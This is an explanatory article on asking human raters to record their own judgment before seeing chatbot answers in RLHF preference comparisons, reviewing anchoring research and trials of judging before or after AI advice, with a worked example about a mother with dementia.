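# Asking raters for their own judgment before they see model outputs

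## How model answers pull the people who rate them

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge the chatbots' answers. The companies use these judgments to train new models and to decide which of two models is better. In the most common version of the task, a preference comparison, the rater reads a user's message and two or more answers to it, called candidates, and marks the best one. Usually, models write all the candidates, and the rater records nothing until after reading them.

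This model-first order is convenient, but a rater who would have answered the user one way may change their mind after reading the candidates and leave no record of the change. In a rater-first protocol, the rater records a judgment on the user's message before seeing any candidates.

Suppose a user writes: "My mother has dementia. Every evening she asks when my father is coming home. He died three years ago. Should I lie to her?" One answer suggests responding to the feeling behind the question, inviting the mother to talk about her husband, then moving on to something soothing. Another suggests saying that he isn't here just now and offering her a cup of tea. Both recommend gentle deflection, as does every other answer the model produces. But many people would answer differently. Some think the mother has a right to the truth, at least the first time she asks, while others would tell her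 outright that he is at work and see nothing wrong in it.

### Preference comparisons and reward models

Preference comparisons are one step in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how companies collect them. In an early Anthropic interface, the rater holds a conversation with the model and then chooses between two possible replies. The answer scale often has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Most training pipelines then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the rater chose.

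The candidate answers normally come from the model in training or a closely related one, because developers assume such data works best for the later stages. As a side effect, the answers are likely to share that model's tendencies.

The comparisons then go into a reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a single number, r, for any answer to a given message. The standard version assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

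P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is about 73%. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the rater's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if B. Over many thousands of comparisons, this pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

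Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Lambert concludes that a "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and may not be good. In the dementia case, a vote for A raises A's score relative to B's. That vote gives no direct information about how raters would have compared either answer with one that advised telling the truth, so the reward model has to score such an answer from what it learned in other comparisons.

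### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when something a person saw earlier influences a later judgment, whether or not it should. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described it for numerical estimates, where people start from an initial value and adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune to give subjects a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

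Online workers, who do much of the rating in published studies, anchor too. In *Online panels in social science research*, a similar task about the height of Mount Everest produced anchoring in every sample. The effect was larger among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk than among members of another panel who had failed the study's screening, which suggests that careless people aren't the only ones who anchor.

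The term "anchor" can cover written answers as well as numbers, since *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* counts specific pieces of text among the possible anchors. But the number on the wheel held no information about the United Nations, whereas a model's answer may well contain a reason the rater had not thought of, such as that the mother may grieve afresh each time she hears the news. A rater who changes sides for that reason has learned something, but their vote looks the same as the vote of a rater who changed sides because the answer was fluent and came first. Evidence that model answers move raters therefore doesn't by itself show that the answers mislead them.

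Some of the influence is clearly undeserved, though. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They hid those instructions from the raters and asked them to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check facts. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The raters reported fewer errors in the authoritative answers than in the cautious ones, but the researchers found more. In the authoritative answers, the researchers found errors 24.6% of the time, while the raters reported them 2.2% of the time. For the cautious answers, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. The researchers concede that their own checks are not strictly unbiased.

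A task that raters do before rating can influence their scores, just as model text can. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who first went through a fixed list of error types gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who never saw the list. So a protocol that puts another task before the rating has to account for that task's influence.

Raters are probably more open to this influence on value-laden questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology to argue that people often have no settled preference to report and instead form one on the spot from whichever considerations are salient. A rater facing the dementia question might care about honesty, the mother's distress and what she would have wanted before she fell ill. Reading two candidate answers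 that are mostly about comfort will make comfort more salient to the rater.

Ghafouri and colleagues' own data support part of their argument. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of harmfulness ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that unstable ratings can substantially affect such datasets, but it does not show that the model answers caused the instability. The researchers accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better.

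### When the wanted answer is missing

A comparison can fail even when anchoring hasn't changed the rater's opinion. A rater who believes that the mother should hear the truth, and still believes it after reading both candidates, can only choose between two deflections and will pick the less bad one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Across 21 models and a set of everyday prompts, they found that on average only 15% of four-answer sets included an answer that leaned toward traditional values.

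The two failures call for different remedies. Asking raters for their own view first does not supply a missing answer, and adding that answer does not stop the others from influencing raters. The failures are also hard to tell apart afterwards, because the record shows the same preference for A over B whether the candidates persuaded the rater or the rater had nothing better to choose.

### How far suggestions can move people

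In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) directly measured how model answers influence annotators, in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The annotators labeled text rather than making comparisons. They read quotes from recorded community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and ticked every label that applied from a list of 20. The labels included "Employers" (as an influence on someone's health decisions) and "Mistrust or Skepticism". People reasonably disagree about such labels, and agreement among annotators in a preliminary test ranged from low to medium.

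Five people labeled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted as the crowd's decision if at least three of them chose it. The control group worked unaided. Other groups saw labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had proposed for the same quote, in one of three formats:

- a list under the quote, headed "Suggested tags:"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI:"
- the suggested labels already highlighted in the answer form

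The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They also ran control and plain-list groups on 200 quotes from a second set of conversations, held in Boston, using 41 labels. Each annotator worked in only one condition, usually on 20 quotes.

The researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time, and they did not.

| Conversations | Suggestions shown | Average seconds per quote |
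|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, plain list | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, list marked as AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4, already highlighted | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama, plain list | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, plain list | 84.4 |

Annotators who saw suggestions had to answer an extra question on each quote about how helpful the suggestions were. That question may explain the added seconds, so it is safer to conclude that suggestions saved no time than that they slowed people down.

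Annotators' labels changed a great deal when they saw the model's suggestions. For each quote, Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of the model's suggested labels that the crowd also chose. The New York crowd agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them and with 81% to 87% when it saw them, depending on the format. Under a stricter rule requiring four of the five annotators to choose a label, agreement rose from 24% to between 56% and 65%. Unanimous agreement rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted on the form. Llama's suggestions had a somewhat weaker effect, with 65% agreement when three of the five annotators had to choose a label.

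Changes of this size can alter what a study concludes. Unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, which made it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's plain list applied it to 19, which tied it for second.

The shift also made the models look better. The researchers scored each model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. GPT-4 scored .47 and Llama .44 against the unaided crowd's labels, but each scored .79 against labels from annotators who had seen that model's suggestions. The models' own labels were the same in both comparisons. GPT-4's score on the label "Health Education & Support" rose from .20 to .76. Its score on "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where it had already matched the unaided crowd well,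 stayed at .81.

Nothing in the annotators' behavior would have revealed that the suggestions were influencing them. They failed 11.6% of the basic comprehension checks, with no significant difference between conditions. In New York, those who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers. They rated the suggestions 1.24 on average, on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2. Telling them that the tags came from an AI did not noticeably change that rating. Agreement among annotators went up because everyone assigned to a quote saw the same suggestions, and a quality-control team would normally take higher agreement as a good sign.

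Schroeder and colleagues raise the possibility that suggestions help newcomers learn to do the task properly. The experiment cannot rule this out, because a subjective task has no independent answer key. Llama's labels agreed with GPT-4's (.62) more than either model's labels agreed with the unaided crowd's, so the two models seem to interpret the codebook similarly to each other and differently from most people. This agreement does not show that their interpretation is better. The annotators were also crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and specialists might resist the suggestions more.

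For preference comparisons, the experiment is good evidence that the pull exists and can be strong, but it is a poor guide to its exact size. Raters have to read the candidates they compare, whereas a labeling team can still do its task without the model's suggestions. No annotator recorded labels before seeing the model's, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have helped. Trials that compare the two orders could test this.

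### What the rater sees under each design

Raters must see the candidates at some point, called the reveal, so a protocol can change only what happens before the reveal and which candidates appear at it. The first judgment is whatever the rater records before the reveal, and the final judgment is the rating or choice that follows. The table applies the usual order and four alternatives to the dementia question.

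| Design | Before the reveal | At the reveal | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-first order (usual) | The rater records nothing | Candidates A and B, both recommending deflection | A or B |
| Verdict first | The rater sees only the user's message and records a short answer, such as "Tell her the truth the first time she asks" | A and B | A or B |
| Considerations first | The rater sees only the message and lists what should matter: honesty, the mother's distress, her earlier wishes | A and B | A or B |
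| Full answer first | The rater sees only the message and writes the reply that the user ought to get | A and B | A or B |
| Human-written response added | The rater records nothing | A, B and a reply by a person who advises telling the truth gently | A, B or the human reply |

Recording a rater's verdict, list of considerations or full answer before they see the model outputs helps guard against anchoring. It also shows how far each rater moved, which Schroeder and colleagues could not observe. If a rater writes "tell her the truth" and then prefers A, the developer at least knows that there is something to explain. Adding a human-written response addresses a different problem, that the answer a rater wants may be missing from the candidates. The designs can be combined by using a full answer that one rater writes before seeing the outputs as a candidate for other raters.

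A rater's own first judgment is also a starting point. Tversky and Kahneman found that people adjust too little even when the initial value comes from their own unfinished calculation. Asking raters for their judgment first protects them from the model's opinion, but it may make them less willing to revise their own. For example, a rater who has just decided that the response should tell the truth may undervalue a good argument for deflection.

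## Deciding whether a first judgment is worth asking for

Anyone considering a rater-first protocol has to weigh two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Reducing one can easily increase the other. For example, a rater who ignored the model completely would avoid over-reliance but learn nothing from the model.

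Several research groups have tested whether people do better when they judge before or after seeing an AI's advice. Their participants examined X-rays, planned lessons, swapped ingredients, and predicted re-arrests and loan defaults. None of them compared chatbot answers, but their tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could look for both kinds of mistake.

### Telling over-reliance from ordinary error

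A person whose wrong answer matches wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. To find out whether the advice caused the mistake, researchers can use a task called a judge-advisor system, in which a person makes a first prediction, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, describes this design as widely adopted. The first prediction lets researchers sort the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. The table uses the definitions in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

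| First prediction | AI advice | Person keeps the first prediction | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Incorrect self-reliance is a form of under-reliance. When a person's first prediction matches the AI's advice, we can't tell whether they relied on the advice, because they may simply have kept their own answer.

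An experiment in which everyone makes a first prediction can measure how much people rely on the AI, but it can't show whether making that prediction changes the final decision. Testing that requires a comparison group who see the AI's advice from the start.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) ran such a comparison with 240 trainee teachers from a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it. An answer counted as right only if both matched the experts' choice. Yan randomly assigned the trainees to three arms. One arm recorded a judgment before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third worked without AI. The two arms with AI went through the same 12 scenarios in the same order.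 The AI's recommendation agreed with the experts in six and was misleading in the other six.

Under misleading advice, trainees who judged first had 1.91 times the odds of a right final answer (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59) compared with those who saw the advice first. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If half the answers in the advice-first arm had been right, an odds ratio of 1.91 would mean that about 66% were right in the judge-first arm. Trainees who judged first were also much less likely to reproduce the misleading recommendation in full (odds ratio 0.40). Yan excluded some trainees because of poor data quality, which left 218 in the main analysis. Including everyone in the two AI arms who had usable outcomes lowered the odds ratio for a right final answer only slightly, from 1.91 to 1.81.

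In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found a related benefit among online workers. The 199 people in their analysis looked at photographs of meals. They had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions and correctly identified the ingredient to remove for 75% of the meals.

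Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without a note of how confident the AI was. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which the researchers hoped would make people think harder:

- "update", in which people answered alone and could revise after seeing the suggestion
- "on demand", in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion
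- "wait", in which the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they did so 27% of the time. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

These results support judging first less directly than Yan's do, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs. They found no significant differences among the designs and gave no separate figure for "update". A 30-second wait may therefore work about as well as recording an answer, and a team that used it would not have to pay for the extra answers.

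The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys demanding thought, which participants reported in a short questionnaire. A fully correct answer required removing the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement. When the advice was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose with the forcing designs from 2% to 11% among participants who scored high on the questionnaire. Among those who scored low, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by around 20 percentage points on the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove.

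### When the advice is right

In Yan's six scenarios with good advice, the odds of a right final answer were 0.82 times as high for trainees who judged first as for those who saw the advice first. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.13, so the trial could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy. If 80% of the advice-first group's answers were right, the interval would correspond to about 71% to 82% for the judge-first group.

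The evidence from professionals is more worrying for a team with experienced raters. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool showed its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then revealed the output and could revise their diagnosis.

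Radiologists in the one-step workflow marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, against 65% in the two-step workflow. The researchers also compared findings just above and just below the 60% threshold. These should be about equally likely to be present, so a jump in diagnoses at the threshold suggests that the flag influenced the radiologists. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points in the one-step workflow and 11 in the two-step workflow. Some of the 11-point jump may reflect real differences between the X-rays, because the two-step radiologists hardly ever changed a diagnosis after the flags appeared.

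They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of those on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. Most of the revisions (47) added a finding that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had not marked. This reluctance to revise lowered their accuracy, since the AI was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for radiologists in the one-step group and 90% for those in the two-step group.

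Accuracy is not very informative here, though, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, and marking every finding absent would have scored 93%. A more useful comparison is the share of findings marked present that were really there, which was 52% for the AI, 42% for the one-step group and 39% for the two-step group. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size.

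Fogliato and colleagues also compared cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, using findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least. Seeing the AI's output first helped when the AI was right, with the one-step group scoring 96% and the two-step group 94%. It hurt when the AI was wrong, with the one-step group scoring 62% and the two-step group 66%. This helps explain why the one-step group did only slightly better overall, despite following a more accurate AI more closely.

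The same trade-off can appear when people don't record a first judgment. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw an AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price, but no prediction. Withholding the prediction improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance, but slightly increased under-reliance.

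### Effects on overall accuracy

Buçinca and colleagues found a large benefit when the advice was wrong but none across all the meals. People identified the ingredient to remove 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% when the suggestion appeared immediately. Gains were also small or absent in two larger trials, both using risk predictions.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited online workers to estimate risks from short profiles. In one setting, 1,156 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again before trial or fail to appear in court. In the other, 732 people predicted whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases under one of six conditions, including working alone, seeing a risk model's prediction with the profile, and making a prediction before seeing the model's. The score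 for each case was one minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scored 1 and a prediction of 50% scored 0.75 regardless of the outcome.

| Condition | Average score, defendants | Average score, borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's prediction shown with the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then the model's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

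Predicting first gave the best human scores in both settings, by a statistically significant but very small margin over seeing the model's prediction immediately. Part of the improvement came before the reveal. People's first predictions averaged 0.772 for defendants and 0.799 for borrowers, well above the scores of people who worked without the model. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the model's predictions on earlier cases trained people to make better ones on later cases. Raters might improve in the same way, but after enough reveals, their first judgments may reflect what the model tends to write even before they see its answer to the current message.

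Predicting first also reduced one form of bias. People who saw the model's prediction immediately tended to estimate a higher risk than the model did for Black defendants and a lower risk for white defendants, with an average gap of 2.3 percentage points. Among those who predicted first, the gap was 0.6 points.

A later trial with a similar task found no gain in accuracy. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, had 531 online workers predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years. For 25 offenders, half the workers saw a risk model's estimate at once and half gave their own answers before seeing it. Final yes-or-no predictions were 57.4% accurate for those who saw the estimate at once and 57.6% for those who answered first. The model's accuracy was about 66%.

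More surprisingly, the people who answered first ended up closer to the model. Their risk estimates started an average of 18.8 percentage points from the model's and ended 13.3 points away, while the final estimates of people who saw the model's number at once were 16.1 points away. The weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first judgment, averaged 37%. A person who began at 60% and saw a model estimate of 40% would typically have moved to about 53%.

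Given this result and the radiologists' reluctance to revise, a designer can't assume a first judgment will make people rely on the model less. In this trial, giving a first judgment made people rely more on the model's number, perhaps because they noticed the disagreement. It did not change how often their yes-or-no predictions matched the model's.

### Working out the net gain

These results make more sense once the cases with right and wrong advice are weighed according to how common they are. Let w be the share of items on which the model's advice is wrong. Let e be the errors avoided, meaning the rise in accuracy on those items when people judge first. Let c be the corrections lost, meaning the fall in accuracy on all the other items. Then:

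net gain = w × e − (1 − w) × c

Suppose judging first raises raters' accuracy from 50% to 70% when the model's advice is wrong, and lowers it from 90% to 86% when the advice is right. Then e, the gain, is 20 percentage points and c, the loss, is 4. The table uses these invented figures for 1,000 items and two models, one right 70% of the time and the other 90%.

| Model accuracy | Errors avoided | Corrections lost | Net change in right answers |
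|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 × 20% = 60 | 700 × 4% = 28 | +32 |
| 90% | 100 × 20% = 20 | 900 × 4% = 36 | −16 |

The same protocol helps with the weaker model and hurts with the stronger one, even though it would prevent five errors for every correction it lost if the model were wrong half the time. Judging first has a net benefit only if the model's error rate, w, is above c / (e + c), which in this example is 4/24, or about 17%.

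The published figures are enough to estimate this break-even point for two of the trials. Buçinca and colleagues reported accuracy for all the meals and for the 25% on which the AI was wrong, so accuracy on the rest can be calculated. When the suggestion appeared immediately, people removed the right ingredient from 56% of all the meals and from 8% of those with wrong advice. Their accuracy when the advice was right must have been (56% − 0.25 × 8%) / 0.75, or 72%. The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs. Those designs therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the advice was right and raised it by 19 points when the advice was wrong.

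| Trial and measure | Errors avoided (e) | Corrections lost (c) | Break-even share of wrong advice | Actual share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, ingredient to remove | 19 points | 5 points | 21% | 25% |
| Buçinca and colleagues, removal and best replacement | 6 points | 5 points | 44% | 25% |
| Fogliato and colleagues (2022), findings with least expected disagreement | 4 points | 2 points | 33% | About 6% across all findings |

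The AI was wrong about the ingredient to remove only slightly more often than the break-even rate, which fits the tiny overall difference (56% versus 57%). The radiologists' AI gave wrong advice far less often than the break-even rate, and the two-step group did slightly worse.

The break-even points are very uncertain because they come from small differences between rounded averages. In the radiology trial, the 4-point gain was no larger than the standard error on one of the two scores used to calculate it. Buçinca and colleagues' figures also combine results for judging first with results for two other designs. The table supports the general rule better than it supports any particular threshold.

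Half the recommendations in Yan's trial were misleading. This was a sensible way to test susceptibility to bad advice, but it would make judging first look better on average than it would look with a more accurate AI. The large odds ratio is an estimate of e, and a team has to supply its own w.

The values of e and c also depend on the people and the advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave AI explanations to 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If correct advice helps novices little, they would lose few corrections by judging first, while raters who learn a lot from good answers could lose more. The trial did not compare judging first with seeing the advice first.

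A team also cannot assume that e and c will stay the same as its model improves. Raters who find that a model is usually right may check it less, which would leave more errors for a first judgment to prevent. But the model's remaining errors may be subtler ones that raters would also make on their own, and a first judgment would prevent fewer of those.

#### When some mistakes cost more than others

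The formula gives an avoided error and a lost correction equal weight. A team can change this by multiplying the errors avoided by a weight, k. In the invented example with the 90% accurate model, judging first avoided 20 errors and lost 36 corrections. If each avoided error is worth three lost corrections, k is 3, the balance becomes 3 × 20 − 36 = +24, and the protocol is worth using. Medical or legal questions, where a confident falsehood could seriously hurt a user, might justify such a weight.

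Over-reliance is also a bigger concern when several raters judge each item, because they may all repeat the model's mistakes. If five raters each have a 70% chance of being right, independently, a majority vote will be right about 84% of the time, because their separate mistakes often get outvoted. If all five instead follow the same model, and it is right 70% of the time, so is the majority. Real raters fall between these two cases. In the radiology trial, agreement between radiologists was higher in the one-step workflow, at 0.55 against 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also agreed more when they all saw the same suggestions.

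The trials mostly scored people one at a time, so they may understate the value of independent judgments to a team that combines several raters. This applies most clearly to first judgments, because raters make their final judgments after they have all seen the same candidates.

### Applying the rule to preference comparisons

In most of the trials, the AI gave one answer, which the person could accept or reject. A preference comparison shows at least two answers, and they may contradict each other. Suppose a user asks how many days there are from March 1 to May 1. If candidate A gives the correct answer, 61, and candidate B gives 60 in a more polished style, the rater has received both right and wrong advice. A rater who worked out the answer beforehand is more likely to notice that B is wrong, and the trials on wrong advice are a reasonable guide to that benefit.

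If both candidates say 60, a rater who notices the mistake still has no right answer to choose. In this case, a first judgment improves the training data only if the team keeps that judgment or lets raters mark both candidates as wrong. Otherwise, the number of errors avoided in the trials would overstate the gain.

For questions with a checkable answer, the share of wrong advice corresponds fairly clearly to how often the candidates contain an error that could mislead a rater. A team can estimate this by having experts check a sample of candidates. It can estimate e and c by running a small pilot in which some raters judge first and others see the model outputs first, then scoring both groups against the experts' answers. It should do this separately for different kinds of question, since a model may be nearly always right about arithmetic and often wrong about local law.

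Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, took this idea further by adjusting the AI's help for each person and each case. Their participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers first used a small set of each participant's decisions to model the rules that person followed, and let the participant correct the model. They then tested those rules on known cases similar to each new case, to estimate how likely the participant was to judge the new case correctly.

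One aim of the approach was to encourage independent thinking when the person was more likely than the AI to be right, and to use anchoring when the AI was more likely to be right. In an experiment with 293 people, the three versions tested led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. They also improved accuracy. A labeling team could apply a simpler version by asking for first judgments only on topics where its raters outperform the model.

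Selective use matters because people struggle to adjust their reliance on a model to the quality of its predictions. Green and Chen found that participants couldn't reliably assess their own accuracy or the model's, and those who predicted first did not rely on the model more when its predictions were better. A first judgment may change how much raters rely on a model overall without helping them tell good advice from bad.

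The rule is harder to use where experts disagree. Even the radiologists' answer key was partly a matter of opinion. It came from the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, whose agreement on these X-rays was only 0.44 on the same scale as before. The AI's flags also had their influence mainly on the disputed findings. When the AI flagged a finding on which the researchers expected a lot of disagreement, 73% of the one-step group's diagnoses marked it as present, compared with 64% in the two-step group. On the other findings, the gap was close to zero. The researchers did this analysis after seeing their main results, so it is only suggestive.

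If the pattern holds for preference comparisons, a first judgment will make the most difference on the questions where it is hardest to tell whether the difference is an improvement. Yan's scenarios come closest to such questions because they asked for a choice of action and a reason for it, but experts had still decided the right answers in advance. For the question about the mother with dementia, a team has no agreed list of right answers to calculate w from. It can still ask for first judgments on a sample of such questions to see how much the candidate outputs change its raters' judgments.

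## Asking for a verdict or a full answer first

A team that asks raters for their own judgment first has to decide how detailed it should be. A one-sentence verdict takes seconds, while a full answer takes minutes and some skill but also records reasons, tone and content. A list of considerations falls between the two. The trials on judging first mostly recorded choices or numbers, so their results apply more directly to verdicts than to full answers.

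### A verdict with a confidence rating

For the question about the mother with dementia, a rater might see the user's message followed by this prompt:

> In one sentence, what would you advise this person to do? Please use your own judgment and don't consult a chatbot.
>
> If you have no view, choose "I don't know". If it depends on something the message doesn't mention, choose "It depends" and say what.
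>
> *(Appears only after a written answer.)* How sure are you? Slightly / Fairly / Very

The prompt doesn't list possible answers, because a list such as "tell the truth", "lie" and "change the subject" would suggest ideas to raters before they had thought about the question, even though it would make the verdicts easier to analyze. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators readily adopted the labels they were shown. For a question with a checkable answer, such as the number of days between two dates, a box for the number is enough.

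The team stores the rater's sentence or chosen option, the confidence rating, and when the rater opened the message and submitted the verdict. The software should lock the verdict before it shows the model outputs, so raters can't edit it to match their final judgment.

To compare verdicts with candidates, someone sorts both into the same categories, such as truth, deflection and lying, preferably without knowing which candidate the rater chose. Suppose both candidates recommend deflection, and a rater writes "Tell her the truth the first time she asks" and then picks candidate A. That choice doesn't show a change of mind, because neither candidate recommended the truth. If candidate B had recommended it and the rater had still picked A, the team would have good reason to count it as a change. If the rater's verdict had been deflection, like both candidates' advice, the choice would mainly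 show which candidate handled it better.

The confidence rating helps the team interpret a change of verdict. A rater who was only slightly sure may have had little reason to keep the first verdict. A change by a rater who was very sure deserves a closer look, although the team can't use the first verdict to explain the change, because it contains no reasons.

### A full written answer

The prompt for a full answer could read:

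> Write the reply you think this person should get, as if you were sending it to them. Aim for 50 to 150 words. Spelling and style don't matter.
>
> Please write it yourself, without a chatbot or other AI tool. If you don't know what to advise, choose "I don't know" and say what you would want to find out first.

The same rater might write: "I'm so sorry. The first time she asks in the evening, I'd tell her gently that he died, and sit with her while she's upset. If she asks again that night, you don't have to go through it again. Ask her how they met." (A real answer would probably be longer.)

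The team stores this text, the times and, for reasons explained below, a record of typing and pasting. It can then split the answer into parts and check whether each candidate contains them.

| Part of the rater's answer | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her that he died, the first time she asks | No | No |
| Respond to her distress | Yes | No |
| Invite her to talk about him | Yes | No |

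The short verdict alone would have suggested that this rater disagreed with both candidates. The full answer shows that the rater disagreed with A on one point but agreed with it on two others, which explains why they preferred A to B.

A computer can make a rougher comparison by measuring how similar two texts are. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "Tell her he has died" and "Never tell her he has died" share five words out of six, a similarity of 0.83, although they give opposite advice. Such measures may help a team find answers worth reading, but someone still has to read them.

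A difference in wording between a rater's own answer and the candidate they pick doesn't always mean they changed their mind. Many raters can recognize a good reply more easily than they can write one, and they may pick a candidate because it expresses their view better than they did.

Raters have to write their own answers before they see model outputs if those answers are to be independent. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators compared two summaries and wrote feedback on one before writing an ideal summary of their own. This order may produce better summaries, since annotators can borrow the best parts of what they have read, but those summaries can't show what the annotators would have written unaided.

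### Working precedents

Projects that write test questions for AI models often have people answer before they see anyone else's answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes one such set of 4,326 short factual questions. One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered it without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time. OpenAI traced half of the remaining 5.6% to mistakes by the third person or the automatic grader, and half to real problems with the questions. It therefore estimated that about 3% of the dataset was faulty.

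*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used a similar check for multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories. Three or five validators read each passage and chose one of four options for each question. Directly below, they marked whether the question had a single best answer. The researchers combined the validators' answers with the writer's and kept a question only if one option had a majority and most validators considered the question clear. About 88% of the 7,620 questions passed. For about 4%, the final label differed from the writer's answer, so the validators caught some errors they might have missed if asked only to approve that answer.

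Both projects treated disagreement as a sign of a bad question. A team asking about the mother with dementia should keep the disagreement, because it shows what raters think. The team should also not copy the bonus that Pang and colleagues paid for matching the majority. When a question has a clear right answer, the bonus rewards careful reading, but on a moral question it would reward guessing what other people think.

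The closest precedent in the training of chatbots comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers hired labelers to compare pairs of summaries, and the labelers worked in this order:

1. They read the summaries without the original post and wrote a "naive interpretation" of what each seemed to say.
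2. They read the post.
3. They compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, which showed how confident they were that one was better.

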